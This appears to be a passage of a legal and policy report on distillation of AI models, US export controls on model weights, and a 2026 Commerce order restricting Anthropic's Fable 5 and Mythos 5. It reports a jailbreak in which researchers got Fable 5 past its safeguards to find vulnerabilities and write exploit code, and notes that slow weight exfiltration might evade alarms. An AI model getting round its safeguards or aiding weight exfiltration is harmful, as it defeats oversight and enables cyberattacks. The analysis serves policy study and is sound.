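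A contract binds only the parties who agree to it. Suppose a hobbyist collects 100,000 answers from a chatbot and posts them online, and a company trains a competing model on them. The company never agreed to the chatbot's terms. The hobbyist may not have broken them either, because AI companies generally let users share outputs. Even if the hobbyist did break them, they probably could not pay substantial damages. Researchers already publish large collections of model answers, so this situation is common.

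A claim against someone who did accept the terms may still fail, because copyright law might pre-empt it or because it could face an objection under competition law. Courts are more suspicious of a company that deals only with customers who promise not to compete than of one that refuses to deal at all. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a court allowed a suit to proceed that accused LinkedIn of giving companies better access to its data interfaces if they signed non-compete agreements. The developer would also struggle to quantify its loss, since it claims no ownership of the answers.

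The licence-breach case from the start of this report depends almost entirely on contract. The company that downloaded the weights accepted the ban on training a competitor, so the ban is binding, subject to the same objections. Developers usually enforce open-source licences by threatening to withdraw copyright permission, but that threat has little effect if the weights have no copyright. The provider of a closed-weight model can at least close the distiller's account, while the developer of an open-weight model can't cut off a company that already has the file.

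Henderson and Lemley reported in 2024 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its model terms. They suggest that AI companies are reluctant to sue because the companies scraped much of their own training data. A developer that won against a distiller might strengthen the claims of websites whose terms it had ignored.

### Computer misuse and other claims

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is poorly suited to a simple breach of terms of service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a competing model on a model's answers is in much the same position.

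The developer would have a better claim against a company it had expressly barred from access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found a violation where a company kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Such a claim concerns the company's access to the service, not its training of a student model, so it would not necessarily stop the company from using that model.

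California's law of trespass to computers is even narrower. Under *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a claimant must show harm to the computer system itself, which millions of ordinary questions might not cause.

A US developer could also sue in China under the general clause on business ethics that protected Douyin's model. But Douyin relied on a close match between the two models' structures and parameters, and distillation does not produce such a match.

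### What securing the file leaves open

A developer can encrypt its weights, restrict access to a few employees and sue anyone who steals them, but a distiller uses the model's answers, which the developer cannot keep secret because it sells them. Limiting the number of questions or showing less of the model's reasoning makes distillation harder, but also makes the service less useful to some honest customers.

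The weights file is still worth protecting, because a thief gets the whole model at once, including abilities the developer has not released. A distiller has to pay for training and gets only an imperfect imitation of the abilities it asked about. But a competitor that fears prison or a large damages award for stealing weights has a reason to choose distillation, which carries much less legal risk. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) warns that a distilled model may inherit a leading system's capabilities without its safeguards. The think tank believes existing computer-fraud and trade secret law is probably inadequate against large, state-affiliated campaigns.

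### The accusations of 2026

Google said in February 2026 that attackers had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times while trying to clone it. That is only about twice the number of answers used to train Alpaca. In April, a State Department cable told US diplomats to raise the distillation of American models with foreign governments. *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* (TechRadar, 2026) reports that the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July Anthropic was calling for tighter export controls and saying that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. This raised the question of whether giving a foreign company access to a model could count as an export.

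Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the most detailed accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

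The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to its scale, its targets and the unauthorised access, which they say broke the US companies' terms of use. Some of the details are questionable. The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, but training on that model's answers is hard to describe as theft because OpenAI had published the weights under a permissive licence.

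The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied the earlier accusations, saying Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". DeepSeek's makers say they developed their model independently, according to Hrdy. But the agencies consider distillation the core of all six companies' development strategy.

### Sanctions and bills

As of December 2026, no US developer appears to have sued any of the six companies over distillation. The advisory imposed no penalties, but it recommended that developers look for suspicious use, share information with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

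The government could put the companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that US suppliers need a licence to deal with. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so over distillation by mid-October. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, and House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators noted its listing in their November report on Chinese models. The security agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026 despite the listing, so a listing alone may not stop a determined company.

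The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act*, a bill in Congress, would make such penalties more likely. It would require the government to assess foreign attempts to extract the abilities of closed American models and publish a list of those responsible. It would also authorise sanctions and Entity List placement, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. The government could then act without proving that anyone took a trade secret or broke a contract. The bill would not help the developer in the licence-breach case, because it covers only closed models. The Center for Data Innovation wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

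The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that it would cost $35 million by 2031, if Congress provided the money. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. A second, milder bill from October, which is bipartisan, would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

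## The US export control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

From January 2025 to November 2026, US regulations contained an export control written specifically for model weights, although the government never enforced it. Export controls apply to the weights file itself, which a distiller does not need, and they can restrict the file's owner as well as a thief.

### How the Export Administration Regulations work

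The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president regulate exports to protect national security and support foreign policy. The president does this mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover commercial items, including those with military uses. An item can be a physical product, software or technology. "Technology" here roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

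An exporter first determines whether an item is subject to the EAR. Nearly everything in the United States or of US origin is, along with some foreign products made with American technology. The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS placed model weights under ECCN 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so it treated them as technology rather than software. The entry and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Some exports qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. An item that is subject to the EAR but fits no entry on the list is labelled EAR99, and exporters can send it to most countries without a licence.

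The rules also apply to an item after it leaves the United States, if someone re-exports it to another country or transfers it to a new user in the same country. A deemed export happens without anything crossing a border. For example, if an engineer from India on a work visa opens a file of controlled technology in California, that counts as an export to India by the employer.

Sending a file abroad is an export, and so is making software available for download there. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has historically not treated foreigners' remote use of a program on a US server as an export, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that view, a company does not export its model's weights by offering a chat service to foreign customers, because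 they receive only the model's answers. A company can also store an end-to-end encrypted file abroad without exporting it, if the encryption is strong enough and the company does not deliberately keep the file in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. The company can therefore keep encrypted backups of the weights abroad, but it would have to decrypt them to run the model there.

### The published exclusion

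Published technology and software are generally not subject to the EAR. Section 734.7 treats them as published once they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example in a library or on a website that anyone can visit. Some encryption software, and files that let a machine make a gun, are exceptions. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download and share therefore needs no export licence, even if a company on the Entity List downloads them. Separate sanctions laws may still restrict the developer's dealings with that company.

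Weights that a developer gives only to vetted researchers do not count as published. Open-weight licences are harder to classify because many impose conditions. A ban on redistribution might take the weights outside the exclusion, but a ban on harmful uses probably would not, since the test concerns passing the file on.

A public leak raises a similar difficulty because the definition does not expressly require the owner's consent. Someone who downloads leaked weights could argue that they are now published, but it is less clear whether that argument would also protect the person who posted them.

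### Counting training operations

ECCN 4E091 covered the parameters of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, subject to exclusions. The Bureau of Industry and Security used training computation as a rough measure of ability because models of a given architecture generally perform better when trained with more of it. The Bureau set the threshold at 10²⁶ because the weights of models below that threshold were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models.

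The entry explains how to count. In a simple network, a prediction takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections takes another four. Training therefore needs about six operations per weight for each example. The courier network has two weights, so each delivery record takes 12 operations and a thousand records take 12,000. For a language model, the examples are tokens:

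operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold. A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens. The formula assumes that the model uses every weight for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so training them takes fewer operations than their size suggests.

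Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and selecting data did not. The entry also had a rule that would have covered many distilled models. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training that model too. A small distilled model could therefore exceed the threshold because the other model's operations counted towards its total. The rule did not apply to published data, so a developer might have avoided it by posting the other model's answers online first.

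The table applies these rules to several models. It assumes that no published model is advanced enough to exempt them.

| Model | Operations counted | Did 4E091 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, 10¹² parameters, 2 × 10¹³ tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Closed model, 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ tokens | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| The same smaller run, then 5 × 10²⁵ operations of further training | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
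| Closed student trained with 10²⁵ operations, 20% of them on unpublished answers from the first model | 1.3 × 10²⁶, plus the cost of generating the answers | Yes |
| The first model, after its developer publishes the weights | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No |

### Open models and the moving threshold

The entry excluded published weights, in line with section 734.7. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now", because small companies could build products on them and independent researchers could study their safety. Controlling publication would also have raised free-speech questions.

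The control also excluded private weights made by adapting an open-weight model, if the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. A start-up that spent 10²⁵ operations fine-tuning a published model would have needed no licence under 4E091 to send its version abroad.

Another exclusion covered closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free. To apply this exclusion, a developer had to estimate how many operations it would take to match the best published model on common benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. If the estimate was 3 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations fell outside the control. The developer could rely on any official guidance or opinions, or ask BIS for a classification.

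This exclusion meant that any developer anywhere could loosen the US control by publishing a strong enough model. The estimate could only rise, because the entry said it should not fall as training methods improved. The test also compared the two models' training operations, not their abilities, so a developer with secret, more efficient methods could have trained a closed model that was better than any open one and still stayed below the threshold. BIS knew such methods existed, since it cited them as one reason closed models were ahead.

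### Where the weights could go

Weights covered by 4E091 needed a licence for every foreign destination. By default, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused applications for recipients based outside the United States and 18 other places. Twelve of the 18 were in Europe, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, and the rest were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS defended this policy by pointing out that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to all of a model's capabilities.

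Companies based in the favoured group could use a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It let them receive weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, if the storage site met certain security conditions. Access therefore depended more on where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters than on where the weights were stored. Poland, like many EU members, was outside the group, so a Polish company in Warsaw would have faced a presumption of refusal, while a French company could have kept American weights in a secure data centre in the same city.

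The deemed-export rule had a separate exemption for permanent regular employees of companies based in the favoured group. Without it, an American laboratory might have needed a licence for each foreign engineer with access to its weights. A visiting researcher on a short stay would not have qualified for the exemption.

The rule added no restrictions on remote use through chat services or programming interfaces, so a company in Warsaw could have paid to use a model whose weights it could not receive.

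### Weights trained outside the United States

The control also reached weights that had never been in the United States. A foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with certain US technology. The January 2025 version covered weights above the threshold if a developer had trained them on advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security believed that nobody could reach 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with US technology. A laboratory in Lyon that trained a large closed model on such chips could have needed US permission to send the weights to India. Fine-tuning the model or compressing its weights would not have removed the requirement.

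In May 2025, BIS advised that all advanced AI chips designed by companies based in China were probably subject to the EAR, because their makers had probably used American software, technology or tools at some stage. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three Huawei Ascend chips that BIS named. On this reading, the control on model weights might have covered even a Chinese model trained on Huawei chips, though the United States would have found it very hard to enforce this inside China.

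BIS also warned American cloud companies about customers that were US subsidiaries of companies based outside the favoured group. Such a subsidiary could rent American servers to train a model above the threshold domestically, then send the weights to its parent. BIS told cloud companies to ask these customers whether they planned to export the model. If a customer did, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. A cloud company that failed to ask risked liability for aiding an illegal export.

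### Security conditions for storage abroad

The licence exception would have made exporters responsible for security at the data centre that received the weights. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulations in a database of AI policy documents, contains the conditions:

- The site had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified data in the cloud, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
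- Areas with core servers could have no windows, and the site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- Weights had to be on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.
- The operator had to limit how much information could leave through any interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights.
- Staff with unescorted access needed vetting, and the operator needed a programme to detect insider threats.

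The limit on outgoing information was the requirement most specific to AI. If an interface could release enough data to extract the weights within six months, the operator could provide access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface secured against extraction. For a 5.6-terabyte file, the threshold is about 355 kilobytes per second, much less than an ordinary home broadband connection can carry. A thief who copied the file that slowly might not trigger a conventional alarm for sudden large transfers.

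Under the personnel rules, operators were supposed to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country such as China. People who had worked for private companies based in such a country needed extra vetting of their continuing ties. These conditions would have been an important model for weight security, but they applied only to weights stored abroad, not to those a developer kept in the United States.

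### How the control ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump's inauguration, but most companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department called the Biden administration's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

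An agency normally has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one, and BIS did not do so for another 18 months. In the meantime, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, considered whether the announcement itself had followed the law. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect.

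Commerce argued that its policy only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) rejected this argument on 12 May 2026. GAO found that the policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress, because in practice it suspended the duties of everyone the January 2025 rule covered. The promised repeal was only a plan, so it did not yet count as a rule. GAO also noted that the January 2025 rule remained legally in effect.

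The opinion did not restore enforcement of the control, because GAO cannot order Commerce to enforce a regulation. It did show that a company that sent covered weights to Poland in early 2026 without a licence was technically breaking the regulations, though Commerce's own announcement would have given the company a strong defence.

BIS removed 4E091 in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept a few parts of the 2025 rule, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

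The November rule restricts access to chips, not the transfer of model weights. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A Chinese company with stolen weights could find it harder to rent enough chips abroad to run the model at scale.

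### What still covers weights

Unpublished American weights remain subject to the EAR, but they have no entry of their own, so most are probably EAR99. A model built specifically for hacking might fit one of the entries on intrusion software, and weights trained for a weapons system could fall under the State Department's separate arms-export rules. For an ordinary commercial model, the remaining restrictions depend mainly on who will receive the weights and how they will use them.

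A developer needs a licence, for example, if it knows that the recipient will use the weights to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or if the recipient is a military-intelligence agency in China or Russia. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a developer cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs. Embargoes further restrict exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

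An American developer needs a licence to send unpublished weights to Z.AI, because the company is on the Entity List. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to companies that listed firms own, but it soon suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a developer does not need a licence to send weights to any unlisted subsidiary of Z.AI solely because Z.AI owns it, but does need one if it knows the weights will go on to Z.AI.

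BIS can also restrict help with training. Under its May 2025 guidance, as Akin Gump summarises it, Americans may need a licence to support the training of an AI model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Supplying weights for further training could presumably count as support.

BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement without a public rulemaking. The Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic in June 2026, five months before it removed 4E091. The repeal therefore ended a general rule with published thresholds and exceptions, but the government could still restrict particular models.

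### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom appears to list model weights specifically in its export controls. Both control lists cover some computers, software and technology, and both exempt software and technology in the public domain. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 also lets national authorities require a licence for an unlisted item that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, in a country under an arms embargo, to a military use. The United Kingdom has similar powers. Authorities could use these powers to restrict an export of weights to a suspicious buyer, but a French developer ordinarily needs no EU export licence to send a large closed model to India.

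China regulates some AI technology more directly. In 2020 it restricted exports of several more technologies, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis, speech synthesis and some interactive AI interfaces, which gave the Chinese government a say in any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The catalogue of restricted exports does not appear to list model weights, but a company that sent a recommendation system's trained weights abroad would probably be exporting a restricted technology. It is less clear whether the restrictions cover general language models. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that China does not ordinarily use these rules to stop companies publishing such models.

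### Penalties

ECRA has both criminal and civil penalties. An individual or company that wilfully violates the export rules can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, and an individual can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The same limits apply to attempts, conspiracies, and aiding and abetting.

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was originally $300,000, and adjustments for inflation had raised it to about $374,000 by 2025. If a developer licensed its weights abroad for $50 million without a required export licence, the penalty could therefore reach $100 million. A transfer to the company's own foreign data centre has no sale price, so the fixed amount might apply, although several transfers could count as separate violations. BIS can also ban an offender from exporting.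 For a developer that relies on foreign customers and data centres, a long ban could cost more than the fine.

Civil liability generally does not require intent, so an owner can be liable for carelessly exporting its own weights. While 4E091 was part of the export regulations, an engineer who copied covered weights to an unapproved server in Brazil could have put the employer in violation, even if both believed the transfer was legal. Today the more likely mistake is sharing unpublished weights with a research partner without checking the Entity List. BIS is usually more lenient with an owner that promptly reports its own violation.

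If hackers break into an owner's network and send model weights abroad, the owner's poor security alone would not ordinarily make it an exporter, because the hackers sent the file. But if the owner had moved covered weights to a foreign site under the 2025 licence exception and ignored the storage conditions, that transfer would have been a violation, whether or not anyone later stole the file.

An engineer who stole unpublished weights and knowingly took them to a Chinese military-intelligence agency without a licence could be prosecuted under ECRA as well as trade secret law. For the ECRA charge, prosecutors would not have to prove that the developer had taken reasonable measures to protect the weights. If the engineer instead took them to an American competitor that employed only US citizens, there would be no export, and the developer would have to rely on trade secret law and contract.

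## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide its two newest AI models to any foreigner. Commerce had no published rule on the use of AI models, so it sent an is-informed letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement on one company. Anthropic understood the order to cover people who only typed questions into a chat page and would never receive the weights. No court has decided whether export law covers such use.

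### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Until further notice, the company needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign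 person' wherever located", according to the text in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

A foreign person here is any foreign company or anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. The order therefore applied to a customer in Paris and to an Anthropic engineer on a work visa in San Francisco. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

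The penalties made it risky to leave the models running. Lutnick threatened criminal charges in his letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), and even unintentional violations could have led to civil penalties. The fixed maximum civil penalty in 2025 was about $374,000 per violation, so if each foreign user counted as one violation, failing to identify a thousand of them could have cost Anthropic about $374 million.

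On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the exemption. Fable 5 stayed under the order, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about who used the models, because it could vet a short list of partners but not the general public. Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

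Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that his letter gave no details. Anthropic itself published four commitments. It would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard on security and evaluation. None of these commitments specifically requires Anthropic to guard its weights better. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter blocks more harmless programming requests as well.

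### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who described a copy of the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official also accused the company of "recklessness" that had damaged the government's trust, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

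Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When the company published the statement, it had received only verbal evidence from the government. It later tested other models on the exploit from Amazon's report, and all of them could produce it, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. If those tests are right, the order could not have kept this particular ability from Chinese intelligence, because a Chinese company already offered a model with it.

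The government's better argument is that a small bypass could lead to a larger one. Fable 5 had the same hacking abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of them. But Anthropic says that no tester had found one, and that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Commerce has not published a technical assessment that would let outsiders judge which account is right.

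### Testing the two authorities

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, the export control statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One way to impose these controls under the section is to inform a person that a licence is required, which supports Commerce's use of a letter. The section also has no list of target countries, so it fits a worldwide order better than the second provision.

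Under section 4817, however, the government is supposed to identify the technology first, through an interagency process with public comment. On 18 June members of Congress asked whether Commerce had done this (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order had undergone no interagency review and needed none. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it is a poor answer under section 4817 unless the government had already identified the models as an emerging technology.

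The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in listed countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The law firm considers the order's scope unprecedented because it covered every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

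Commerce could reply that diversion can start anywhere. A Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Canada, and an online service cannot easily tell who is behind an account. This would justify requiring licences for suspicious customers or for countries where resellers operate, but all use by all foreigners is harder to describe as "specific" exports. The order also left American users free to pass on the same answers, and an intelligence service could recruit one of them.

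Applying either provision also assumes that Anthropic was exporting something the EAR control. Under the EAR, technology must be information required for some item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick named no such item in his letter. The firm adds that Commerce had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. ECCN 4E091, which Commerce had never enforced, covered only closed weights and added no restrictions on remote use.

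### Does answering a prompt export the model?

When a customer in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia, the server runs the text through the weights and sends back an answer, while the weights stay in Virginia. This is an export of the model only if Anthropic sent the model abroad. Serving a foreign user inside the United States is a "deemed export" only if Anthropic released technology or source code to that person.

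The government has trouble showing that using Fable 5 involves a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to technology is not necessarily a release, because the technology has to be revealed. Fable 5 users see its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code, though a skilled user might infer some details of these from the answers.

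BIS itself advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Companies have relied on these opinions and another from 2011 for years, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the BIS website in June 2026. BIS can change its position, and none of the opinions concerned a model that could write working exploits. But it would normally announce such a change to everyone who had relied on the old position, whereas Commerce applied a new reading to one company in a private letter.

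Congress also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. It is weaker evidence than the regulations themselves, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

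Commerce could first reply that access amounts to a slow release of the model because of distillation. The Harvard essay answers with the rule on object code, the compiled form of a program. Under section 734.13, giving source code to a foreign person in the United States can be a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a determined engineer can recover something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access a release. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the exemption applies only inside the country and sending controlled object code abroad is still an export. The cases also differ in that a distiller never receives the original weights, whereas the recipient of object code has the program.

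Rozenshtein suggests a stronger argument, which avoids the problem of release by focusing on the model's answers. If Fable 5 gives a customer in Paris the information needed to develop controlled hacking software, that answer may itself be controlled technology, and it has plainly crossed the border. An answer that helps the same customer plan a holiday contains nothing controlled under the EAR. This argument could justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers. To justify a ban on every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the two kinds, a factual point the parties disputed. Lutnick's letter was about the models and identified no controlled answers.

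Commerce might also look to sanctions law, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Treasury acts under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers more than exports. That statute also protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

Anthropic could also make a weaker argument, that the EAR's exclusion for published software covers Fable 5. The Harvard essay considers this plausible, but it is hard to call the model published when millions of people could use it and only a few organisations could download it or pass it on.

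On balance, the existing rules do not support treating a model's ordinary answer as an export of the model itself. BIS was more cautious in its November 2026 rule on remote computing power, which attaches the licence requirement to the hardware. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the older opinions on cloud computing without overturning them entirely.

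### Handing over the weights

Most of these difficulties would not arise if Anthropic sent the weights file to Paris. The recipient could run the model on their own servers, remove its safeguards and keep using it after Anthropic closed their account. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, and according to the Harvard essay, access to them is probably a release. A developer that runs its model in a data centre abroad therefore exports the weights, even if customers there see only the model's answers.

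Access inside the United States is slightly less certain. BIS classed weights as technology in 2025, so an engineer on a work visa who opened the file would receive a deemed export. But developers claiming copyright argue that weights resemble object code in some respects, and the deemed export rule excludes object code. If a court accepted the comparison here, opening the file in California would not be a deemed export, though sending it to Paris would still be an export. The government could persuasively reply that a person who can inspect the weights and knows the architecture has everything that makes up the model.

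An order limited to the weights would have spared Anthropic's customers and mainly affected its foreign engineers. Rozenshtein warns that it might have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce seems to have recognised this problem by 26 June, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5. A lasting control of this kind could also make it difficult for American developers to hire abroad. The 2025 rule largely avoided this problem by exempting regular employees.

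### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. One of its customers, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued after employees in Canada lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. Legion also argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

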